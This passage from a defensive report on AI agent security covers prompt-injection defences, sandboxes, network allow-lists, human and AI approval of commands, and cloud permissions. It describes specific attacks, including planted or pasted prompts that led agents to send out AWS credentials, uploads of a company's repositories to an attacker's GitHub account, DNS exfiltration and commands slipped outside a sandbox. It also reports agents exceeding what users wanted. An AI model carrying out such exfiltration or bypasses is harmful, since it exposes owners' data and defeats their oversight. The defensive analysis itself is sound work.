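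Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test of Progent, a related defence that checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%. The researchers tested only one weak model and one style of adaptive attack, and their company builds security tools on this principle.

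CaMeL is hardest to apply to open-ended shell work. When the engineer asks the shop's agent to find out why the order service crashes and fix it, the first model has to write a plan before anyone has read the log, but the right repair depends on the log. The plan could cover familiar faults by having the second model pick a cause from a fixed list, each with its own repair. An attacker could then at most trigger the wrong repair. If the fault isn't on the list, the agent has to either ask the engineer or let text from the log shape a command, which gives up CaMeL's guarantee.

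A shell also makes the labels less useful. One command can read dozens of files, and if any of them is untrusted, the command's output may have to be labeled untrusted too. After a few commands, that label could apply to nearly everything the agent has learned, and a strict policy would block almost every change the agent tried to make.

Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem for these designs is tasks in which untrusted text has to determine what the agent does. Undefended agents are also most vulnerable on these tasks. In AutoDojo's tests of an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, a fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to text the agent read, such as a to-do list on a web page. It succeeded at most 63.9% of the time when the request was more specific. When a user asks an agent to fix whatever is wrong with a server, what the agent reads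 likewise determines most of what it does.

### Three capabilities in one agent

A simpler approach is to avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of capabilities. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant text that gets an agent with all three to steal data, and removing any one blocks the theft.

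Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Including changes matters for ransomware and wipers because an agent can destroy backups without sending anything outside the company.

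The shop's repair agent has all three properties. It reads customers' text in the log, its role gives it access to their records, and its shell can change the server. The shop could remove customers' text from the log, but the agent might then miss the order that caused the crash. Meta suggests a similar approach for an internal coding agent, filtering its sources by author. The shop could instead have the agent work on a test copy with no credentials or real customer data. Or it could let the agent read everything but not make changes, and have an engineer do the repair.

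Meta also allows an agent's abilities to change during a session. For example, the agent could search the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The web text would still be in the agent's prompt, so this is safe only if the agent also loses the ability to change those systems.

The rule depends on the owner knowing what the agent can reach. The shared cache connected Cline's issue-handling agent to the publishing tokens, even though the agent might have seemed to follow the rule.

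Checking agents one at a time can miss the same problem. Under AgentCore's old default role, the shop's delivery agent could contact its refund agent, so together they had a combination that neither had alone. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and notes that a person may approve a harmful action without reviewing it.

### What the security agencies advise

On 30 April 2026, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, announced the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced it the next day. Agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK also contributed. The guidance and David C's article both warn that an attacker can use an agent as a confused deputy, and both recommend that owners restrict its privileges. Their agreement on these basics is unsurprising,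 because the UK contributor, the National Cyber Security Centre, had published David C's article.

David C advises against using a model only where the owner can't tolerate the remaining risk. The joint guidance is stricter, telling organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access" and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped before giving it to an agent.

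Part of the reason may be that the guidance covers more than prompt injection. In one of its examples, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. Even a model that ignored all planted text could still clear the logs, because the insider asked the agent directly. Narrower permissions would prevent this.

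The documents also differ in how they relate agents to older security problems. David C warns that people experienced in web security often misjudge prompt injection because it looks like SQL injection. Under the guidance, organisations should manage AI within their existing security frameworks. An owner can follow both by using established methods to control access and monitor systems, without expecting a complete fix for prompt injection.

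A strict reading of the guidance would rule out many jobs that companies already give to agents. But the law firm A&O Shearman summarises it as recommending gradual deployment that starts with lower-risk tasks, which suggests that the agencies expect some agents to take on more over time. Under David C's approach, the shop could keep its repair agent if it removed the agent's access to customer records and backups and accepted the risk of an attacker disrupting the order service. Under the joint guidance, a live order service might be too sensitive for an agent to repair.

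## Sandboxes, network limits and human approval

The owner of an agent with a shell can limit its commands in three ways. A sandbox restricts what a command can touch on the machine, egress control restricts where it can send data, and an approval rule makes the agent wait for a person. All three have drawbacks for users, who often switch them off for that reason.

### What a sandbox shares with the host

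The lightest sandbox is a process restriction, in which the operating system checks each file and network address a command tries to use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that Claude Code does this with features built into macOS and Linux, and that the rules also cover any program the command starts. A container goes further and gives the command its own file system, but it still uses the kernel (the core of the operating system) of the host, the computer the sandbox runs on. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through another layer to reach the host.

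| Type of sandbox | What it shares with the host | What it leaves exposed | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restriction | The kernel, and all files the rules don't block | Any readable file, which may include cloud keys | Little delay, but some ordinary commands fail |
| Container | The kernel, and folders the owner connects | Connected folders and any secrets inside | Setting up and starting the container |
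| Virtual machine | Folders the owner connects | Connected folders and any secrets inside | A slower start, and less visibility for security software |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the last of these drawbacks. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. Companies found that their security software could not monitor activity inside it, and Anthropic could offer them only activity logs to collect afterwards. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside.

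Even a virtual machine doesn't protect the folders the user connects to it. Cowork can connect a folder as read-only, or let the agent write to files but not delete them. Blocking only deletion would be weak protection against ransomware if the agent could still overwrite files with encrypted versions.

### What coding agents do by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation, and covers only shell commands. The tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules. Codex's sandbox is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a mode called Auto-review, which runs shell commands in a sandbox when they can work within its limits.

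| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer | Cursor in Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell sandbox | Off | On | On where possible |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The project folder | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | Blocked until the user allows a site | Blocked | A list of common developer sites |
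| Who reviews other actions | An AI reviewer on most individual and team plans | The user | An AI reviewer, then the user if the agent persists |

Zed, which makes a code editor, also sandboxes its agent's shell by default, with no network access and no writing outside the project.

These defaults restrict writing more than reading. Cursor's agent can read files anywhere on the computer unless the user chooses a narrower setting, which Cursor added in October 2026. Claude Code's sandbox also allows reading outside the project. Programmers often keep their cloud keys in a standard file in their home folder, so a hijacked agent might be able to read them. Only the network limit would then stop the agent from sending them out. OpenAI lets Codex users block the agent from reading chosen files, which is safer.

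Anthropic argued in 2025 that a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. Without a network limit, an agent could send out the keys it reads, and without a file limit, it could tamper with its surroundings to gain network access. The company overstated the protection when it claimed that its sandbox left even a successful injection "fully isolated". Its current documentation warns that an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read, and one with write access to a project can alter the code.

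Exceptions can also weaken a sandbox. When a command fails in Cursor's sandbox, the agent can ask to run it again outside, and a small AI model reviews the request. Claude Code has a process outside the sandbox that decides which commands must run inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that persuasive planted text or a tired user's click could lead that process to let a command run outside the sandbox.

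### Credentials inside AgentCore's virtual machine

On 28 September 2026 BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing privileged access, published an attack on AgentCore's Code Interpreter, where agents run programs. The attack exploited an incomplete blocklist in the package-installation function of AWS's developer kit, a flaw AWS had disclosed in June. The attacker controlled only the name of a package but could use a specially written name to add their own command.

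Infosecurity Magazine reports that Firecracker, the software that isolates these virtual machines, contained the attacker's command. But the interpreter's role was available inside the virtual machine, and BeyondTrust's researchers read its temporary credentials. An attacker could have used them to reach any other AWS services the role allowed. BeyondTrust noted that this might look like the application's normal activity in AWS's logs.

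The theft was possible only if text an attacker could influence reached the installation function, the developer kit was a vulnerable version, and the interpreter had a role attached. Updating to AWS's first fix was not enough, because BeyondTrust got past it and AWS had to issue a second. An interpreter without a role would have had no credentials to steal, whichever version of the kit was installed. BeyondTrust therefore recommends attaching a role only where the code needs access to AWS.

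The isolation protected AWS's machines and other customers, but not the role's credentials. The same weakness could affect AgentCore's agents and browsers as well as the interpreter. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains that they also run in Firecracker machines that make their roles' credentials available inside the machine.

### Lists of permitted destinations

The strictest control on outbound traffic is to block network access entirely. Most coding work involves downloading packages or documentation, so owners usually allow a list of destinations and block the rest. The sandbox sends all traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards requests, and the proxy blocks any request to an address that isn't on the list.

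In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher on the company's internal attack team emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. One of its ordinary-looking steps told Claude to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Training Claude to distrust planted text did not help, because the instructions came from its own user. A network limit would have blocked the outside address no matter who gave the instructions, and a file limit would have kept Claude from reading the credentials.

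Codex's cloud version avoids part of the inconvenience by running a job in two stages. It downloads packages and uses any secrets during setup, then removes the secrets and disconnects from the internet before the agent starts. This suits a programming task whose needs are known in advance, but the online shop's repair agent might not know which package it needs until it has found the fault.

Other products keep the agent connected to the internet and rely on a list of allowed sites. Cursor's default list includes package libraries, GitHub and Google's cloud services. GitHub's Copilot agent also has a default list. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the agent's proposed code change with the address and the command responsible, so the owner could learn of a failed attack. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected sites and requires approval for unfamiliar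 ones.

An agent restricted to approved sites can still leak data if attackers can open accounts on one of those sites. Mandiant tested an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and build pipelines. According to Help Net Security, the testers told the assistant it was part of an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them to the testers' account, which the network limit allowed because GitHub was an approved site. The testers needed only an ordinary GitHub account and the ability to send messages to the assistant.

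Removing GitHub from the list would have prevented the theft, but it would also have disabled an assistant that managed code there. The company needed to restrict which GitHub account could receive its code, which a list of sites can't do.

An outside researcher found the same weakness in Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's servers. The researcher put a file containing hidden instructions and an Anthropic API key in the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the researcher's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only that the traffic was going to Anthropic. Anthropic has since changed the proxy to reject any request that doesn't carry the session's own token. It concluded that approving a site means approving everything an attacker could do through it.

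A network limit may also have gaps. AWS once advertised AgentCore's most restricted network mode as "complete isolation". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) showed that data could still get out through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, and AWS closed this route by April 2026. GitHub warns that Copilot's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts. An agent can also get out through anything inside the boundary that has wider access, as OpenAI's agents did through the internal package service in the Hugging Face incident.

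The same kind of proxy can protect credentials on a cloud machine. Codex has a proxy that blocks private and machine-local addresses by default, which would include the AWS metadata service. But the user has to turn the proxy on, and if they give Codex's commands network access without doing so, that access is unrestricted.

### Keeping a secret outside the agent's environment

An agent can use a service without having the key to it. Claude Code's web version does this for Git:

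1. The agent's Git program sends its request to a proxy outside the sandbox, along with a limited credential that only the proxy accepts.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the agent is uploading to the branch chosen for the task.
3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the real GitHub token and forwards it.

The real token never enters the sandbox, so planted text can't make the agent reveal it. Docker offers something similar for agents on a developer's own computer, with a proxy on the host that manages the login. A proxy might have greatly reduced the theft from METR, whose attacker obtained an API key from an agent and used it for three weeks. The attacker would have had to keep sending queries through METR's own machine, and METR could have ended the theft by shutting that machine down.

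A hijacked agent can still misuse whatever access the proxy provides. It could upload malicious code to the permitted branch, and the proxy would add the token. If the shop put its repair agent's cloud credentials behind a proxy that forwarded every request, the agent could delete the customer records without ever seeing a key. To prevent that, the proxy would have to refuse deletions or use a role that lacks permission for them.

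A proxy that checks the details of a request can prevent more. A proxy like Claude Code's might have stopped the Mandiant test if it had accepted uploads only to the company's own repositories. But someone has to write those checks for each service, and mistakes in them can be serious. Anthropic found that established isolation software held up across its products, but the proxy it had written for Cowork failed.

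### How carefully people approve commands

A person asked to approve every command can recognise a harmful action that the rules didn't anticipate. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests by Anthropic's earlier count, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rates don't prove that users were careless. A more useful figure would be how often people reject dangerous requests.

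To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on code in an environment made for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

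Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses an AI model to decide whether an action can go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

The testers had less to lose than an engineer working on a live server, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its own product. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence of approval fatigue, because all the testers worked under similar conditions. The 17% also suggests that people miss most dangerous commands even when they haven't seen many requests.

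Constant approval requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point skipped approvals entirely or set Claude Code to run shell commands without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off.

Sandboxing reduces the number of approval requests because commands that can't do much harm can run without them. Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer requests with the sandbox on. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than those without a sandbox. The companies measured different things, and neither figure shows whether people examined the remaining requests more carefully.

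Cursor and Anthropic have since moved away from asking users to approve every command. Cursor stopped offering that mode to new users in May 2026 and made Auto-review its recommended default a week later. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August.

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it still makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In the cases it missed, the reviewer usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

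A test by the company Trajectory Labs can't show that auto mode added much protection against planted text. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without it. The attacks were also written for an older Claude model and did not adapt. AI Now's attack, by contrast, got past AI reviewers in both Claude Code and Codex.

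### Harmless steps with later effects

A person who reads every request carefully can still approve an attack whose effect comes later. Suppose planted text leads the shop's repair agent to propose a small addition to a script that cleans up old logs each night. The engineer sees an edit to a maintenance script and approves it. That night the script runs with the server's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without another approval request.

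An agent that can edit its own settings poses a similar risk. Anthropic warns that if a sandboxed Claude Code session can edit certain settings files, it can add commands that run outside the sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code. Codex and Cursor protect some of their settings from sandboxed commands by default. Anthropic's standalone sandbox program also blocks changes to many such files, but the company advises users to block the rest and to check what an unattended session has changed.

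Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws that caused Claude Code to run code from a newly downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted it. One required only that the attacker put a settings file in the project. Anthropic fixed the flaws by having Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

For changes like the one to the nightly script, the shop could require a second approval before the new version goes live. The engineer would then review all the agent's changes together, instead of one edit in the middle of a repair. This is slower, and it still depends on the engineer noticing what the new lines do.

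### Approving only irreversible actions

Another approach is to let the agent run most commands in a sandbox and require a person's approval only for actions that would be hard to reverse, such as deleting backups, publishing software or sending data outside the company. If the shop's agent needed 80 commands to find a fault and one of them deleted files, the engineer would get one request instead of 80 and would have time to check which files the agent was about to delete and why.

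Some current agents already ask for approval before certain destructive actions. Codex always asks before a connected tool takes an action that the tool's own description labels as destructive, but a badly written or malicious tool might omit the label. Cursor asks before its agent deletes files, including with the shell's usual deletion command. This protection has gaps, as MS-Agent's list did, because an agent with a shell can also destroy data by overwriting it. Users can also set Cursor to ask before every AWS command, which covers more actions but brings back many of the approval requests.

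The request also has to include enough information for the person to decide well. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of requests to run something. A plan explains what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often doesn't, though people may also have more opinions about plans. When asked to approve deleting files, the engineer could decide better if the request showed how many files would be deleted, whether a backup exists, and that the suggestion came from a customer's order.

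The owner can forbid actions the agent never needs, so that nobody has to decide whether to approve them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rules against specific actions apply even when the user has turned off all approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

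## Limiting an agent's identity and permissions

Sandboxes and approval rules act on an agent's commands before they run. Once a request reaches the cloud interface, its success depends on whether the agent's identity has permission to make it. To limit the damage from a hijack, an owner therefore has to know everything an attacker could reach through that identity, which may be far more than the permissions listed for it.

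### Counting what an agent can reach

Defenders can measure an agent's blast radius exactly by drawing the cloud account as points and arrows. Each identity and each resource, such as a database or a stored file, is a point. An arrow from an identity to a resource means the identity has permission to act on it, and its label names the action.

Some resources have a role of their own. If an action gives someone control of such a resource, another arrow runs from the resource to its role. Running code on a cloud machine, for instance, lets an attacker use that machine's role, while reading a stored file gives control of nothing. The blast radius of a compromised agent *a* is then:

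R(a) = every resource that a chain of arrows leads to from *a*

The size of the blast radius is the number of resources in R(a). This is a worst case because it counts everything the agent could do, including actions its model would probably refuse. AWS likewise tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow.

Suppose the online shop now has 30 agents in one cloud account, each with its own memory store, code package and code interpreter. The shop gave every agent a role that covers the whole account, like the default role that Unit 42 found in AgentCore's starter toolkit. A hijacked agent can then act on all 90 of these resources. If the shop limits each role to the agent's own resources, a hijacked agent can act on only three.

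### One interpreter with an administrator's role

The fall from 90 to three reflects the possible damage only if those three resources don't give access to others. Unit 42 noted that an AgentCore interpreter uses its own role. Suppose a developer once gave one of the shop's 30 interpreters an administrator's role and forgot about it. That role covers all 500 resources in the account, including the customer database and the backups. The other 29 interpreters have no further access.

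| Role of the hijacked agent | Resources it can act on directly | Resources it can reach by following every arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the whole account | 90 | 500 |
| Covers only its own resources, for 29 of the agents | 3 | 3 |
| Covers only its own resources, for the agent with the administrator's interpreter | 3 | 500 |

Counting only direct permissions gives the same figure, three, for an agent that can damage almost nothing and one that can delete the company's data. The average blast radius is also misleading. With narrow roles, it is (29 × 3 + 500) ÷ 30, or about 20 resources, which isn't close to the true figure for any agent.

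Narrow roles still help, because an attacker who hijacks one agent at random has a 1 in 30 chance of reaching the whole account, instead of being certain to reach it. But attackers don't choose at random, and the agent with the powerful interpreter may be the easiest to hijack if it also reads customers' messages.

The shop should narrow all 30 roles and also take the administrator's role away from one interpreter. Narrowing the roles removes 30 × 87 = 2,610 arrows but leaves the worst case unchanged. The second change takes a minute and removes only one arrow, but it reduces the worst case from 500 resources to three and could save the business.

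Even a correct count treats all resources as equally valuable. Three resources might all be stores of old chat messages, or one might be the only backup of the customer records. The labels on the arrows also matter, because an agent can leak a backup it can read and make an attack permanent if it can delete the backup. For ransomware and wipers, checking whether any chain of arrows ends in deleting or overwriting the backups is more useful than counting the resources the agent can reach.

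### What each measure removes

An owner can remove arrows in several places. The obvious first step is to give each agent its own identity, which removes the arrow from that agent to a role it shares with others. This alone doesn't shrink the blast radius. If each of the shop's 30 agents has its own copy of the account-wide role, each can still reach everything it could before.

An agent on AWS's AgentCore can have its own identity and still have broad permissions. According to AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service automatically creates a "workload identity" for every agent a customer deploys. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* says this identity stays the same wherever the agent runs and however it logs in. Until September 2026, an agent with such an identity could still have the toolkit's broad default role.

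Separate identities make the other measures possible. The shop can narrow or disable one agent's role without breaking the other 29, and it can tell from its logs which agent made a request. AWS's guidance on agents puts shared keys, and roles that both agents and people use, at its lowest maturity level, where the owner cannot revoke an agent's access. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues that ordinary access management fits agents badly because it is designed for long-lived human accounts, whereas an agent may exist only briefly and act for many users at once. This industry group proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity.

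Limiting permissions to named resources removes the arrows to the other agents' memory stores, code packages and interpreters. In AWS, a permission names both an action and the resources it applies to, and an asterisk in place of a name stands for every resource of that kind. Unit 42 found such asterisks throughout the toolkit's default role. Replacing them with the names of the agent's own resources takes the shop's agents from 90 to three. The owner can also limit the actions, for example by letting an agent read its code package but not replace it.

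Short-lived credentials stop an outsider with an old copy from using the agent's role, but they don't limit the agent's own access to that role.

An upper limit on a whole account, which AWS calls a service control policy, removes a permission from every identity in the account at once. A request succeeds only if the role allows it and the upper limit doesn't forbid it. If the shop forbids everyone in the account to delete backups, the forgotten interpreter can't delete them either, even though it runs with an administrator's role. This makes upper limits the best protection against mistakes that nobody has noticed. But the limit would also apply to the shop's engineers, who would need another way to delete old backups. For agents, AWS also recommends permission boundaries, which set the same kind of limit on a single role.

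An upper limit on permissions can also block requests from outside the company's own networks. This prevents an attacker from using stolen credentials on their own computer, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent, which sends its requests from inside those networks.

Keeping production, the live systems that customers depend on, in a separate account removes direct access between those systems and everything used for testing. Suppose the shop moves 20 of its agents to a test account and leaves ten in production. Even with roles that cover a whole account, a hijacked test agent can act directly on 60 resources, none of them in production. If the forgotten interpreter is in the test account, its administrator's role is also limited to that account. AWS defended the toolkit's default role by saying that customers should use it only for development and testing, which is reasonable only if testing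 has its own account.

A path between separated accounts can reappear, sometimes in ways that are hard to see. A role that lets a test agent work in the production account creates a path that is visible in the cloud permissions. A build pipeline that copies code from testing to production also creates one, but it wouldn't appear in any list of those permissions. The cache that connected Cline's issue-handling agent to its release workflow was a hidden path of this kind.

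In AgentCorruption, Zenity's researchers used a tool that could only fetch web pages to obtain credentials for the machine's role. A hardened metadata service prevents this, but an agent with a shell can still obtain the credentials unless the owner blocks the service altogether, so the role should have few permissions.

### Why expiry helps little while the agent keeps running

Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent and the owner shuts the agent down after time H. The agent's credentials last for time L, and software on its machine fetches new ones before they expire, so the attacker can use the agent until the shutdown. If the attacker copies the latest credentials just before then, the copy works for up to L longer. The attacker therefore has access for at most H + L.

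If an agent's credentials last 15 minutes and a hijack goes unnoticed for six hours, the agent uses 24 sets of credentials in that time, and the attacker has access for at most six and a quarter hours. With credentials that last 12 hours, the maximum would be 18 hours. The shorter lifetime removes up to 11 hours and 45 minutes of access after the shutdown but does not reduce the attacker's access before it.

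Even 15 minutes after the shutdown may be enough time for an attacker to take over an account, since the intruder in Sysdig's AWS case gained full control of one in less time. An attacker can also use a short-lived credential to create a permanent one if the role allows it. For example, the user that intruder created would not have expired with the credentials used to create it. An agent's role should therefore almost never include permission to create users, keys or roles.

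Some new services automatically renew an agent's access. According to @IT's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, AWS released a public preview of its IAM Credential Broker on 29 November 2026. The broker keeps the long-lived credentials for outside services, such as Salesforce or the data platform Snowflake, and gives the agent only short-lived tokens. A user approves the access once, and the broker renews the tokens in the background so the agent can finish a long task without asking again.

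This protects the lasting credential much as proxies that keep secrets out of an agent's sandbox do. But if planted text hijacks the agent an hour into the task, the user's original approval still covers whatever it does next. The broker also supplies access to Microsoft's and Google's clouds, so an owner who counts only the resources in the agent's AWS account may miss a large part of what a hijacked agent could damage.

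### Credentials that depend on who is asking

An agent that serves a whole company seems to need access to everything any employee might ask about. The design that AWS recommended in August 2026 avoids this by giving the agent almost no access of its own. For the agent that sales and finance employees share in AWS's example, it works as follows:

1. An employee logs in, and the company's login system issues signed tokens that include the employee's department.
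2. AgentCore checks the signature and the department. If either is wrong, it rejects the request before any of the agent's code runs.
3. The agent sends a signed token to AWS, which returns credentials tagged with the department. They last for 15 minutes.
4. The agent queries the database with these credentials, and AWS refuses the query if it asks for another department's part of the table.

The agent's own role has no access to the table and can only exchange an employee's token for credentials. The agent can't make up a department, because changing the token would invalidate its signature. In the diagram, a temporary arrow replaces the permanent one from the agent to the customer records. It appears only when an employee asks a question, and it leads only to the records of that employee's department.

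Outside services such as Salesforce don't use AWS's permissions, so AgentCore exchanges the employee's login for a token that the service accepts. The service then applies its own rules on what that employee may see. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced this feature in 14 AWS regions on 30 April. The token identifies both the user and the agent, so a service that receives it can distinguish an employee's own request from one an agent made for them. The user also no longer has to consent separately for each service, which is convenient but removes a point at which an attentive user might have asked why a question about contracts involved the payment system.

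The design has a gap in how it protects the company's documents. The agent searches them through Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases with its own role, and its own code adds a filter for the employee's department. AWS acknowledges that the application enforces this filter because the permission system can't check it. An attacker who can run code as the agent could leave out the filter and search both departments' documents. AWS suggests a separate knowledge base for each department where a company needs stricter isolation. The claim that a compromised agent can't reach unauthorised data holds for these documents only if the company follows this suggestion.

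### When the user is an administrator

AWS writes that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". This is fair for the database and Salesforce, but the boundaries are those of whoever is using the agent. If an administrator asks about a document, instructions in it could make the agent use the administrator's access, just as instructions hidden in an invoice could make it use a finance employee's.

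This is a serious limit for agents that do technical work, because their users tend to have a lot of access. The engineer who asks the shop's agent to repair the order service may be allowed to change any server and delete any backup. An agent that inherits those permissions can do nearly as much damage as one with its own administrator role.

The remedy is to let the agent do only what both the user's permissions and a separate list for the agent allow:

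allowed actions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do for anyone

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets". If the engineer can act on all 500 resources in the account and the agent's list contains the order service and its log, the agent can act only on those two.

The database part of AWS's example already works this way, though AWS doesn't present it as protection against a hijacked administrator's session. The credentials the agent obtains for an employee allow it only to read from one table, so it couldn't delete customer records even when acting for the head of the company. In the Salesforce part, the agent's access depends on Salesforce's rules for each user, and an administrator's account there can normally see and change almost everything. The company would need to limit the agent's token further or forbid administrators from using the agent from their privileged accounts.

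An attacker may also be able to wait for a user with broader permissions. Suppose a junior salesperson's request leads the agent to read planted text, which causes it to store an instruction in a memory that all users share. The salesperson's permissions limit what the agent can do that day, but when an administrator uses the agent a week later, the stored instruction could take effect with the administrator's permissions. Over time, an attacker could reach everything that any of the agent's users can reach, so an owner who adopts this design should also keep each user's memories separate.

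Some agents run without a user. If an alarm starts the shop's repair agent, there are no employee's permissions to pass along, so the agent needs its own identity and permissions.

### AWS IAM for Agents

AWS announced AWS IAM for Agents at its re:Invent conference in late 2026. The service provides verifiable identities that would suit an agent of this kind. IAM (identity and access management) is AWS's system for controlling who may do what in an account. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that agents will no longer have to work with permissions such as those of a human employee.

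Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a service in preview that is probably the same one, though the article doesn't use that name. The service works with agents on AgentCore and on EKS, AWS's service for running containers. AWS assigns each identity using information from the service that runs the agent, so an agent doesn't get an identity just by claiming it. Owners can refer to these identities in their access rules, and AWS's activity log can show which agent took each action. Agents can also use them to log in to services outside AWS, with tokens or certificates that follow SPIFFE, a public standard for identifying software.

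The main improvement is that AWS can tell agents apart even when they share a role. In the 30-agent example, the shop could keep one role and add a rule that each agent may use only its own memory store, code package and interpreter. A hijacked agent could then reach three resources instead of 90, and the shop wouldn't have to maintain 30 separate roles. If the shop didn't write that rule, the only benefit would be a log that shows more clearly which agent caused any damage.

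Verifying an agent's identity also doesn't reveal a hijack, because a hijacked refund agent still has its real identity. AWS's description of the preview is a reason to expect better logs and simpler rules, but showing how well the service resists attackers would take tests by people who try to obtain another agent's identity or get around the rules.

Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) covers another new service, AWS Greenlight, which Amazon says can mathematically prove that agents stay within set bounds. Inside IT explains that Greenlight derives rules by analysing a company's business processes, security policies and agents' past behaviour. The rules apply outside the environment where the agent runs, so the agent can't switch them off.

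Rules like these could remove arrows that ordinary permissions can't express. A permission can let the refund agent issue refunds, and a rule might limit those refunds to orders that customers have returned. But the proof is only as good as the rules. If the shop's agents have always had access to the backups and sometimes deleted old ones, a rule that Greenlight derives from this behaviour might allow a hijacked agent to do the same. Someone at the shop would still have to read the rules and decide which habits were mistakes.

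### How common excess permissions are

It is hard to say how many companies let their agents share credentials or hold more permissions than they need. ITPro cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in non-human identities. These are the accounts, keys and roles used by agents and other software. ITPro doesn't mention who, if anyone, sponsored the survey.

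The figure shows that companies have more of these identities to manage, but some of the growth may be good for security. If the shop replaced one shared role with 30 narrow ones, it would have many more non-human identities and much less risk. To show whether the problem is getting worse, a survey would have to ask how many agents use each credential and how many of their permissions they actually use.

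AgentCore's starter toolkit is more direct evidence, because anyone who accepted its default role before September 2026 deployed an agent with excess permissions. But AWS has not published how many customers accepted that role or how many have since replaced it.

Owners can check their own accounts for permissions that an agent has but never uses, and AWS's guidance recommends doing this regularly. Removing these permissions reduces the damage a hijacked agent can do without affecting its ordinary work. However, a repair agent may go months without needing a permission and then need it urgently. If the owner removes every permission the agent hasn't used for 90 days, the agent may be unable to deal with a fault that occurs once a year.

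The shop could avoid the choice by splitting the job between two roles. The agent would normally have a role that can only read the order service's log and settings. To carry out a repair, it would ask the engineer for a second role, lasting 15 minutes, that can restart or reconfigure the order service. The software that grants this role would have to require the engineer's approval for each renewal, or the agent could keep the role indefinitely. Planted text could still mislead the agent during those 15 minutes, but the worst the agent could do with the second role would be to break the order service.

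## Backups, detection and shutting an agent off

If a hijacked agent has already acted within its permissions, the owner can still limit the harm by noticing the attack early, cutting off the attacker's access and restoring damaged data.

### Copies, earlier versions and locked backups

A copy that updates automatically also reproduces any damage to the original data. When an agent encrypts the online shop's customer records, the copy soon contains encrypted records too.

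Cloud storage can also keep earlier versions of a file. Panther's *Detecting and Hunting for Cloud Ransomware Part 3* explains that Microsoft's Azure cloud can retain the old version when something overwrites a file, and can hold deleted files for 1 to 365 days. This protects well against mistakes, but an attacker with enough permissions can switch both features off.

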